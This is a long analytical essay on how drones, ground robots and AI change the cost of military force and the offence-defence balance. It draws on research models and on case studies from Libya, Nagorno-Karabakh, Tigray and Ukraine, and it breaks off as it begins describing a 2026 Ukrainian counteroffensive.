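Ground robots are better measured by cost per delivery, because most of them carry loads instead of destroying targets. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95% of robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. The brigade's robots increased their monthly deliveries from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. Across the front, ground robots completed more than 100,000 missions in the period from 1 January to 20 August 2026. The cost per delivery depends on how many trips a robot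 survives, and losses can be high. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back.

### Precise mass

In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue that cheap, accurate weapons help weaker actors compete. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls the combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass". For decades, an army that wanted to strike accurately from a distance needed satellites or reconnaissance aircraft to find the target, bombers or submarines to carry the weapon, and an expensive guided missile. It also needed highly trained people and a plan for using all of these together. Horowitz and Schwartz measured countries' capabilities in eight such technologies and found that the United States had kept a large lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis suggests that this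 lead discouraged some rivals from trying to compete on quality.

They think these barriers have since fallen because manufacturing has improved, knowledge of precision guidance has spread, anyone can buy satellite services, and software can do some of the work of trained operators. Ukraine, whose economy ranked 57th in the world, could build four million drones a year by late 2024. The Houthis, a militant movement in Yemen, used Iranian attack drones and their own versions of them against shipping in the Red Sea, costing shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

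An attacker with such weapons can succeed even if most of them miss. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that an attacker using Shaheds can afford a success rate of 10 to 20%. At $35,000 per Shahed, each hit costs $175,000 to $350,000, which is a good price for damaging a refinery or a ship.

These examples show that poorer actors can cause serious damage, but they are weaker evidence that those actors can win a long production race. The Houthis depended on Iran for technology. Ukraine's defence ministry attributes the growth in its drone contracts partly to support from international partners, so the size of Ukraine's own economy understates the resources behind its drones. Horowitz and Schwartz don't expect cheap weapons to make expensive ones obsolete. Submarines and stealth aircraft can survive if the enemy can't find them, and cheap drones can overwhelm air defences so that an expensive missile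 gets through. A rich state that buys both therefore has options that a poor state with only drones lacks.

### The advantages of scale

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli questioned the assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They argued that a country must first be able to design and manufacture the hardware, then build the organisations and infrastructure to use it. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), they concluded that the cost and complexity of this support, and the experience needed to run it, would put drone warfare beyond the reach of many countries. They therefore thought drones unlikely to redistribute military power.

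Part of this argument now looks dated. The Gillis were writing about advanced drones that depended on a large supporting network, but drones have become much easier to manufacture. Ukrainian companies now build FPV drones from standard parts and adapt free, open-source software to guide them. The Gillis' point about organisation has held up better.

A militia could buy a long-range drone like Ukraine's Lyutyi much more easily than it could build the intelligence service that plans the drone's missions. According to CSIS, the Lyutyi reportedly carries out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. A flight path for such drones usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, which steer them around air defences. One operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and minute-by-minute instructions.

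Good organisation can also stretch a small budget. *Ministry of Defence's state-owned enterprise saves ₴511 million on FPV drone procurement* reports that in 2025 Ukraine's procurement agency held competitive tenders among eight FPV manufacturers and paid 1.55 billion hryvnias instead of the expected 2.06 billion. At the lower price, the same money buys a third more drones. Ukrainian units can order equipment through an online marketplace that delivers in nine days on average, and since March 2026 the defence ministry has used combat data to decide which models to buy.

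Rich countries sometimes do this badly. *How to Lose the Drone War* prices a small drone that the US Army is developing at $70,000 to $170,000, and the air force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft at $15 million to $20 million. A million dollars buys between five and 14 of the army's drones, or 2,000 FPV drones at $500 each. The American drones may be more capable, but they would have to be enormously so to make up for the difference in numbers. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, in a discussion at the Hoover Institution, says that each service's idea of what it is and how it should fight has the most influence on what the American military buys. If she is right, the United States lacks cheap drones mainly because of what its services value, and more money alone wouldn't change that.

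Cheap weapons may also become more expensive. As enemy defences improve, a side needs more range, speed, secure communications and protection from jamming, all of which cost money. After Ukraine learned to shoot down ordinary Shahed drones, Russia introduced jet-powered drones that fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour. The Ukrainian MP Serhiy Rakhmanin says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that Ukraine can design interceptors to match these drones, but that making the interceptors affordably in large numbers is much harder.

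Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones in September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukraine was testing five faster interceptors and expected to have about 400 of one model by the end of October, a tiny number compared with 45,000 ordinary interceptors a month. Zelenskyy said internal Russian documents showed that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. He has an interest in stressing the threat, but if the figure is right, Russia planned to spend more on these weapons in a year than Ukraine committed to all its drones in the first half of 2026. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, and that difference matters more with each move to a more expensive generation of weapons.

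### Parts, factories and people

A country can't always buy the drone parts it needs, even if it has the money. Ukrainian factories built 96% of the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but many of the components came from abroad. CSIS reports that China has banned the sale of key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine. All 14,125 quadcopters in the April 2026 purchase were also models from Chinese companies. Parts that remain available can suddenly become more expensive. In 2026 the defence ministry had to allow price adjustments in its contracts for drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, because the world price of optical fibre had risen sharply. A country that makes its own motors, chips and batteries has an advantage that doesn't show up in a comparison of military budgets.

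The poorer side can also compete by striking its rival's factories to reduce production instead of matching it. CSIS says Ukraine's long-range drones can reach almost any strategically important site in Russia, including factories. Cutting Russian drone output by a tenth would improve the ratio of Ukrainian to Russian output as much as raising Ukrainian output by 11%. Russia can also strike Ukrainian factories. Spreading production across small workshops makes it harder to destroy but loses some of the savings of a large factory.

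Both sides still need people to run the machines, and software that shortens a pilot's training can create more work for engineers. Fitting one Ukrainian targeting system to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, and engineers must keep retraining such systems as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. When the American company Skydio first sent drones to Ukraine, Russian jamming defeated them, and its teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a better model.

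*Ghost in the Machine* argues that more machines also put more strain on industry and supply lines, and that a major war would still need large numbers of people. It notes that the US military had about 1.5 million active members and a base budget of roughly $480 billion in 2008. In 2024 it had 1.28 million members and requested $895 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, the budget per member rose from $320,000 to about $700,000. The smaller force was not cheaper, though many things other than automation contributed to the increase.

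Machines may therefore help most when a country has money but too few soldiers, because it can use them to turn wealth into military strength. A poor country with many recruits gains less from saving labour. Ukraine has fewer people and less money than Russia, so it needs the labour that machines save but relies partly on its allies to pay for them.

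## Does automation help the attacker or the defender?

A side with more money and factories can field more machines, but it has to attack with them to conquer a rival. How much ground the extra machines gain depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to take something compared with defending it. If defence is strong enough, even a side with far more machines may fail to advance, and it is unlikely to win the war militarily unless its opponent runs out of replacements.

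### Measuring the balance

The political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1.

The contest success function can include the balance if the defender's effort is multiplied by a number k:

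p = A^m / (A^m + (kD)^m)

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, A and D are the attacker's and the defender's efforts, and k is how many times more a unit of effort is worth in defence than in attack. Suppose the attacker has a 2:1 advantage in effort:

| m | Chance of success if k = 1 | Chance of success if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 4 | 94% | 16% |

When k = 3, a 2:1 advantage is too small, so a higher m makes the attack more likely to fail. Automation could therefore make battles more predictable and conquest rarer.

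The balance also depends on what the attacker wants. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it is often better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, specific to one objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. Drones might make it easier to wreck a refinery but harder to occupy the town next to it. Air strikes can also succeed militarily without achieving their political purpose. In an essay that Arab48 published in Arabic in August 2026, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre counts more than 13,000 American strikes in that year's war with Iran. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and Scharre concludes that the United States did not achieve its aims.

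A shift towards offence doesn't necessarily make wars worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Strong defence is best for both, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. Strong offence makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. The worst case is in between, where states need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. If automation weakens defence only partly, it could make wars more destructive without making them much more decisive.

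### When both sides add machines

Garfinkel and Dafoe show why doubling both sides' forces can change each side's chance of winning when the defender has many places to protect, although under the contest success function it would not. In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender therefore spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates as many as it can at a few points.

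Their illustration uses ten points and requires a 2:1 local advantage to break through. Suppose that no more than 100 machines can usefully fight on one side at any point, and that attackers lose two machines for each defender they remove. If each side has 100 machines, the attacker sends all of them to one point, where it meets ten defenders. It loses 20 machines and gets 80 through. Larger forces give these results:

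| Defending machines | Attackers through, equal forces | Attackers through, twice as many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 160 |
| 200 | 120 | 240 |
| 300 | 120 | 240 |
| 400 | 80 | 160 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

When both forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps in the defense. With further growth, the defender benefits because it can fill those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, 500 defenders can put 50 at each of ten points, which is enough to stop the 100 attackers that fit at any one point. An attacker with 5,000 machines would do no better, because it still couldn't send more than 100 to each point.

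That last result depends on the model having only one round of fighting. In the example, 100 attackers and 50 defenders would destroy each other, so a second wave could get through unless the defender had replaced its losses. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not usually change the overall pattern, but they had not studied this in depth. In a long war, the defender can probably hold a saturated front only if it can keep replacing its losses there.

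They illustrate the argument with two campaigns of the Second World War. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium instead. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap. In Normandy, the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. Even with a large local advantage, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, and Sword Beach became congested. Germany might have been able to defend every likely site if both sides had had much larger forces. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might have had too few troops ashore.

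The pattern mainly requires that a fully defended point can stop an attack and that the defender can fill every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting. Then 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the missiles get through, so the ship takes 16 hits from 100 missiles and 160 from 1,000, even though it fires ten times as many interceptors. The defender can't simply fill the air with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

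Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate their positions and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. The drones' weapons would also need enough range. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models one swarm attacking another and finds that when the defenders' weapons fall below a critical range, the attacking swarm is as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. The result comes from a single scenario, but it suggests that a defender cannot always make up for short-range weapons by adding more drones.

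Growth in numbers may be the easiest effect of automation to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast it with new kinds of weapons, which lead armies to invent new tactics by trial and error. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts did not realise how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence.

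### Cheap mass against quality

In January 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published a study by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues on how AI could change four competitions in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of the main findings, describes the work as a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, so the findings are closer to informed predictions than to measurements.

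On the first competition, the study concludes that quantity could gain a significant edge over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the calculation behind this. In 1945 Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, and the RAND researchers think this is roughly the largest advantage in quality that a side can expect against a capable opponent. Under Lanchester's square law, having three times as many aircraft cancels that advantage. If 300 fighters with that advantage meet 950 simpler drones, the drones win with about 300 left.

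The result depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, the 300 fighters would destroy all 950 drones and have about 194 left. MacKay's point that a large force can't bring all its weapons to bear on a few opponents also applies here. Air combat may come closer to the square law than Kursk did, since aircraft have less cover than soldiers, but a historical comparison of two aircraft can't show that.

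The value of lower prices also depends on which law applies. The RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The same budget buys 4.7 times as many of the robotic aircraft, which makes up for a 22:1 disadvantage in quality under the square law but only 4.7:1 under the linear law. Against an opponent with nine times the quality, the cheaper fleet wins under the square law and loses under the linear law. The price comparison may also understate the savings, because an autonomous fighter needs no pilot training and an air force could store it for years like a missile. Even so, Burdette and colleagues expect expensive aircraft to keep important roles.

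Large numbers of cheap machines can help either side. Attackers can use them to overwhelm air defences. But in *Swords and Shields*, the drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn expects defensive machines to be cheaper, because many of them don't need to move and their designers know what ground they will defend. Mines and fixed guns, for example, don't need engines. If he is right, a defender will be able to buy more machines than an attacker with the same budget.

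### Finding and hiding

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, the attacker succeeds because the defender doesn't know where to concentrate. Constant surveillance could remove that advantage. In the example with 100 machines on each side, the attacker gets 80 through because it meets only 10 defenders. If surveillance drones spot the attacker gathering and 40 more defenders arrive in time, none gets through. Without that surveillance, the defender would need 400 extra machines to achieve the same result.

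Deception can cancel this gain. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make it increasingly difficult for military forces to hide, which would increase the value of camouflage, deception and decoys. Burdette and colleagues think hiders can remain competitive. They describe "fog of war machines", programs that would coordinate decoys, time movements for when satellites aren't overhead, generate fake radio traffic and reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks had already proposed such automated deception planners and warned that they could make data from multibillion-dollar sensor systems incomprehensible to both people and AI.

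According to ScienceBlog, the RAND study argues that deception should work because combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and a gunner needs only a good enough location for one tank. A better reason to expect deception to work is that even a perfect analyst cannot use information that no sensor has collected.

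In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, the defence analyst Peter Layton describes AI's main use in war over the short to medium term as "find and fool". Machine learning is excellent at picking out objects in a cluttered scene, but an enemy can mislead it. An attacker that can fake preparations at several points, as the Allies did before Normandy, forces the defender to spread out. The defender can also use decoys to use up the attacker's drones. Its task is easier in one respect, because it can keep its real machines still and under cover, while the attacker eventually has to move.

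### Jamming and speed

Jamming tends to help the defender. An advancing force that relies on remote control moves away from its own antennas and towards jammers that the defender has had time to place. Drones that guide themselves or trail a fibre-optic cable reduce this disadvantage, so better autonomy may help attackers more than defenders in this respect.

But autonomy also creates problems for attackers. Kallenborn points out that image recognition depends on its training data, so a machine may fail in fog or snow, or where buildings and plants look different from those in the data. Defenders can also alter the surroundings to confuse it. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9 combat robot struggled to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away, could not fire while moving, and had a much shorter control range than expected. Engineers have since improved such systems, but an army still has fewer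 chances to test them on enemy ground than on its own.

Faster decisions don't clearly favour either side. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, AI can shorten military decisions from days to minutes. An attacker that breaks a line has to exploit the gap before the defender's reserves close it, so the advantage depends on which side speeds up more. If both sides plan almost instantly, travel time becomes the main delay. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in 12 minutes, so a defender with drones in reserve could reach a gap much sooner than one relying on tanks.

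Even at such speed, Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior commanders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, rather than rely on one central AI commander or on swarms that decide everything for themselves. They argue that front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and that AI makes both more capable without removing that difference. CSIS adds that armies should avoid a single large headquarters because cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles can disable it.

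### Attacking the software

An enemy can also defeat an army of machines through its software, which is why the RAND study includes cyber operations. Attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help defenders in the long term by writing code with fewer flaws, although attackers will always get into some networks.

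Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their scaling argument to the same problem. Suppose a system has ten unknown flaws, and each side finds some at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Better tools on both sides would therefore help attackers first and defenders later. If both sides used similar tools and found the same flaws, the defenders' advantage would come sooner.

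This was mostly a prediction in 2019, but such tools are now in use. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) reports that two security firms used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Defenders still have to install the fixes, which may be harder for thousands of robots at the front than for a website. Attackers can also target the AI that guards a network. ScienceBlog explains that someone who takes over a security monitor may gain access to everything it protects.

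### Robot frontiers

Layton makes the fullest case for defence in *Our New Model Robot Armies* (about 2018), which argues that every part of a robotic force works better at home. A defender can spend years placing cheap sensors where they have the best view, connecting them through a tested network and training its AI on data about its own terrain. An invader has to do all of this under fire, in a place it knows less well, against jammers that are already in position. Many robots and drones have short ranges because they carry little fuel or battery power, so the invader also has to bring them forward. Layton concludes that countries will be able to turn their borders into no man's lands, where sensors quickly find any intruder and guns, missiles or drones destroy it.

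Some of this has come true. In *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, Xen and Creedican describe a grey zone in Ukraine, at least 9 to 15 kilometres deep, where vehicles with people aboard aren't worth the risk. They are arguing for a drone-based army, so they have reason to stress the danger, but the figure fits the wider pattern of a front where neither side can safely gather troops. Layton's point about range has held up less well. Ukrainian drone battalions operate out to 80 kilometres and sometimes 300, and specialised teams strike targets more than 1,500 kilometres away. With longer ranges, an attacker can hit a defender's factories and command posts from its own territory, but it still has to get its soldiers across the border.

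An attacker that gets through must then defend what it has taken, without the sensors, networks and local data that Layton says defenders have at home. It also needs constant resupply. Xen and Creedican say that even reusable drones rarely complete more than several missions. If each drone lasts five missions and flies two a day, a unit with 200 drones needs 80 replacements a day. The unit also needs batteries, spare parts and maintenance crews, and its supplies have to cross the grey zone. Ground robots already carry most supplies there, which makes holding a position more feasible, but Kallenborn doubts that an autonomous convoy would respond well to an ambush.

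Drones can keep an enemy out of a field without anyone standing in it. This helps a defender, who only needs the attacker to stay away. It is less useful to an attacker that wants to govern a town, because someone has to enter the town and stay there.

### How an attack could still succeed

A successful robotic offensive would probably have to overcome several of these obstacles at once. Decoys would make the defender spread its forces, and swarms would then destroy its sensors and air defences at the real point of attack. Self-guided drones would keep advancing through the jamming, and supply robots would follow before the defender's reserves could close the gap. The attacker could also try repeatedly. Layton himself expects high-risk operations to become more practical once an army can lose machines instead of people.

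An equal defender can respond to each of these steps in a similar way, since it has decoys, swarms and fast planning software too. The case for offence is much stronger if the attacker's machines are far better. In the invasion example, 500 defenders stopped any number of attackers when breaking through required a 2:1 advantage. If better machines reduced the requirement to 1:1, 500 attackers could strike five points and get 50 through at each, or 250 in all. The defender would need 1,000 machines to close the front again.

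The home advantages Layton describes and the scaling argument don't depend on a technological lead, so they are a better guide to a war between equals. Deception doesn't depend on one either, and a poorer side may be able to confuse a richer one with cheap decoys. RAND's finding on quantity applies to a contest between many cheap systems and fewer, better, expensive ones, so it is of little help in predicting what happens once both sides have many cheap systems. Faster planning favours an attacker only while the defender plans more slowly.

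Such a lead may not last. RAND's December 2026 essay predicts that most AI discoveries will come from private firms and universities using commercial models, and will spread rapidly to rivals. That leaves the United States only a short time to turn them into military strength. Armies also take time to put new technology to use. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks the American military has to overcome. By the time an attacker has enough of the better machines to invade, the defender may have copied them.

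## What have drones and robots decided in recent wars?

Several wars since 2019 have tested these arguments. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to help win a war against Armenia in 44 days. In November 2026 Russia, which has far more drones than Azerbaijan ever had, gained only about 20 square kilometres of Ukraine. For each war, the questions are which side had more automated force, what the fighting settled militarily and politically, and what else could explain the result.

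### Libya and Syria

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examines three early drone wars. Two of its five authors, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, had argued in 2016 that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power. The article tests three common claims: that drones get through air defences and so favour the attacker, that they strengthen weaker sides, and that they make close combat unnecessary. It covers drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude, such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, but not FPV drones.

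In Libya, the Government of National Accord (GNA) in Tripoli fought the Libyan National Army (LNA), which Khalifa Haftar led from the east. Turkey backed the GNA, while the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt backed the LNA. The two sides carried out more than 1,040 recorded drone strikes between April and November 2019. Foreigners supplied and flew the large drones.

The GNA's drones achieved little at first. Turkey sent it 12 TB2s between May and July 2019, but the LNA had Russian-made Pantsir air defences and destroyed nearly all of the drones within a few months. In November Turkey sent two batteries of anti-aircraft missiles and a powerful jamming system called KORAL. The missiles shot down LNA drones and the jamming blinded the LNA's radars, so the GNA could resume its strikes. In 2020 it broke the siege of Tripoli. Over the whole campaign the GNA lost 22 of its 24 drones, while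 the LNA lost between a third and a half of its fleet.

This evidence is unusually useful because the GNA used the same type of drone before and after November 2019, and the drones succeeded only when used with air defences and jamming. The comparison isn't perfect, since Turkey also brought in Syrian mercenaries, whose numbers grew from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer.

Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones helped whichever side was already stronger. In Libya, though, the stronger side was the one with more foreign support, which included drones, so the argument is partly circular.

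The GNA saved its capital but did not reunite the country. When the two sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020, Haftar still controlled the east, and Libya had rival governments again by 2022.

Turkey's campaign in the Syrian province of Idlib in early 2020 shows how quickly an advantage can fade. Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed their air defences, and attacked with drones and artillery. Once the Syrians switched from mobile phones to paper messages, Turkey could no longer track them easily. Syria also deployed Russian short-range air defences, which shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days.

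### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Armenian forces had controlled Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan, since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked in September 2020 with TB2s and about 240 Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Armenia had only a few small drones, mostly for reconnaissance.

Azerbaijan began by converting old Antonov An-2 light aircraft to remote control and flying them over Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, they revealed their positions, and loitering munitions and anti-radiation missiles destroyed the radars. Azerbaijan's drones knocked out around 60 air-defence systems in the opening phase, most of them Soviet designs that struggled to detect small targets. The drones could then attack almost freely. Armenia lost about a third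 of its tanks, partly because its troops kept moving in the open by day.

But soldiers, not drones, won the most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and over cliffs to reach the city of Shusha. Fog grounded the drones, so the soldiers used portable anti-tank weapons and artillery support to fight about 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets. Armenia accepted defeat once the city fell.

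Azerbaijan had advantages besides drones. Turkey supplied it with jamming equipment, advisers and Syrian fighters. Azerbaijan and Armenia had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. If spending stands in for effort in the contest success function, that 3.4:1 advantage gives Azerbaijan a 78% chance of winning when m = 1 and 92% when m = 2, even without any special contribution from drones. Spending alone could therefore explain why Azerbaijan won, but not why it won so quickly.

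The 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh came closest to a decisive victory. Armenia gave up large areas under the ceasefire of November 2020. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day, and nearly all of its ethnic Armenians, more than 100,000 people, fled. Their departure may make the result last, because it left Azerbaijan with no hostile population to govern.

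### Tigray, 2021

Of these cases, the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region comes closest to one in which only one side had automated force. In the second half of 2021, Tigrayan forces advanced south towards Addis Ababa, the capital. The federal government had acquired armed drones from abroad, while the Tigrayans had no air force. In December the Tigrayans retreated to their own region. That month, "Foreign Drones Tip the Balance in Ethiopia's Civil War", a New York Times report, quoted the strategist P. W. Singer calling unmanned systems increasingly "a game changer".

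Drones that could hit trucks on a few long roads would plausibly have forced the Tigrayans to retreat. But the Tigrayans had also stretched their supply lines over hundreds of kilometres, and the Ethiopian government had called up many recruits and had regional militias fighting alongside the army. The government had restricted journalists and communications, so outsiders cannot tell how much the drones contributed.

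The retreat did not decide the war either. Major fighting resumed in August 2022, and the war ended that November with an agreement under which the Tigrayans would disarm.

### Ukraine's slowing front

Russia and Ukraine both have large drone forces. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research institute that maps the front, judged earlier in 2026 that Ukraine had the advantage in drones. Russia is also automating its ground forces. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that Ukrainian forces hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November. Ukrainian officials checked these hits on video, but no independent group has verified them.

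Russia's territorial gains have fallen sharply:

| Period | Russian net gain |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 725 km² |
| November 2025 | 701 km² |
| May to November 2026, monthly average | about 10.5 km² |
| November 2026 | about 20 km² |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from AGI's *Ucraina, novembre segna la maggiore avanzata russa dell’anno* (2025) and those for 2026 from Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. Both report calculations by the news agency AFP from ISW data. The earlier figures include ground that Russia claimed without confirmation and the later ones don't, so the real fall is probably somewhat smaller, though still very large. At 20 square kilometres a month, Russia would need 25 years to take another 1% of Ukraine, which covers about 600,000 square kilometres.

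Both armies could still take ground, though neither took much more than it lost. According to Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), ISW found that Russian troops captured or secured about 197 square kilometres in November, while Ukrainian troops retook or cleared about 214. The difference between these totals doesn't exactly match ISW's net figure, partly because ISW separately counts areas that small Russian groups have entered but don't control.

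Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses that month at 68,104 killed and seriously wounded, which would be the highest monthly total of the war. That is about 3,400 per square kilometre of net gain, or about 350 per square kilometre captured. Only Ukraine has published this figure, and ISW used it without doing its own count.

Fedorov, then defence minister, said in February that further advance becomes "impossible" at 200 casualties per square kilometre. If the November figures are roughly right, Russia's casualty rate rose well above that level and it kept attacking.

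Ukraine held its line with very few soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line brigades were often at 50 to 60% of full strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. So few soldiers could not stop an attack with their own weapons, so Ukraine relied mainly on drones, mines and artillery aimed with the help of drones. This is some of the best evidence that machines can replace infantry in defence.

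Ukrainian officers commonly attribute most casualties on both sides to drones, but there is no reliable independent count. Drones film their own hits and artillery usually doesn't, so the share of casualties caused by drones is easy to overstate. Even if that share is high, drones may not have made the war deadlier, since they may have hit soldiers whom shells would otherwise have hit.

### Machines that take and hold ground

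Machines can stop an enemy more easily than they can take and hold ground. Ukrainian units claim that ground robots have taken and held positions, but almost all the evidence comes from the units themselves.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that machines alone had captured a Russian position in Kharkiv Oblast. Infantry had attacked the position twice and failed. According to its later account in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, the brigade sent four robots, each carrying nearly 30 kilograms of explosives. One blew up the entrance to the bunker and another stopped in front of it. The Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and drones escorted them to Ukrainian lines.

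Video shows the attack but cannot establish everything the brigade says about it. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, describe the claim that this was the first such capture as hard to corroborate. The unit's commander told them that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired", although the brigade had described FPV drones and exploding robots striking it.

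People also had a role at the end. The brigade said that its own forces then secured the position, according to *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025). Another Ukrainian unit had already claimed an attack without infantry in December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, according to *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2024).

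In the best-known claim of a robot holding ground, Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that a single robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. Kirichenko (2026) notes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the robot reportedly needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or more than 20 times in all. No other robot has a comparable published record. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that most last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them.

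Even if the claim is true, the robot kept Russians away from only one position. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, told Kottasová and colleagues that robots would probably struggle to hold territory, as tanks do without infantry.

Most robots carry things. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of robot missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the figures up to August, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the October figure.

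| Month of 2026 | Robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | 9,072 |
| May | 14,059 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

October's total is about 1,000 missions a day, slightly less than one per kilometre of the 1,200-kilometre front. The ministry is again the only source, and units have a reason to report every trip because each successful mission earns points they can spend on equipment. Some of the growth may therefore reflect more complete reporting.

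Deccan Herald says more than 9,000 missions in March were armed, but this is probably a mistake, because the ministry's total for all missions that month was about the same. If combat made up the same share of missions across the army as in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 2%, only about 600 of October's missions were attacks.

Supply missions can still affect who wins. Kirichenko cites a November 2025 BBC report that robots delivered up to 90% of supplies to front-line positions around the city of Pokrovsk. Without the robots, Ukraine would probably have lost some of those positions, or many of the soldiers supplying them.

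### An offensive that worked and one that apparently didn't

Ukraine's largest success with ground robots was Operation Vivaldi, a counterattack near the city of Lyman that ended in October 2026. The Third Army Corps kept the operation secret for four months. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, claimed that it captured 277 square kilometres, or about 70 a month.

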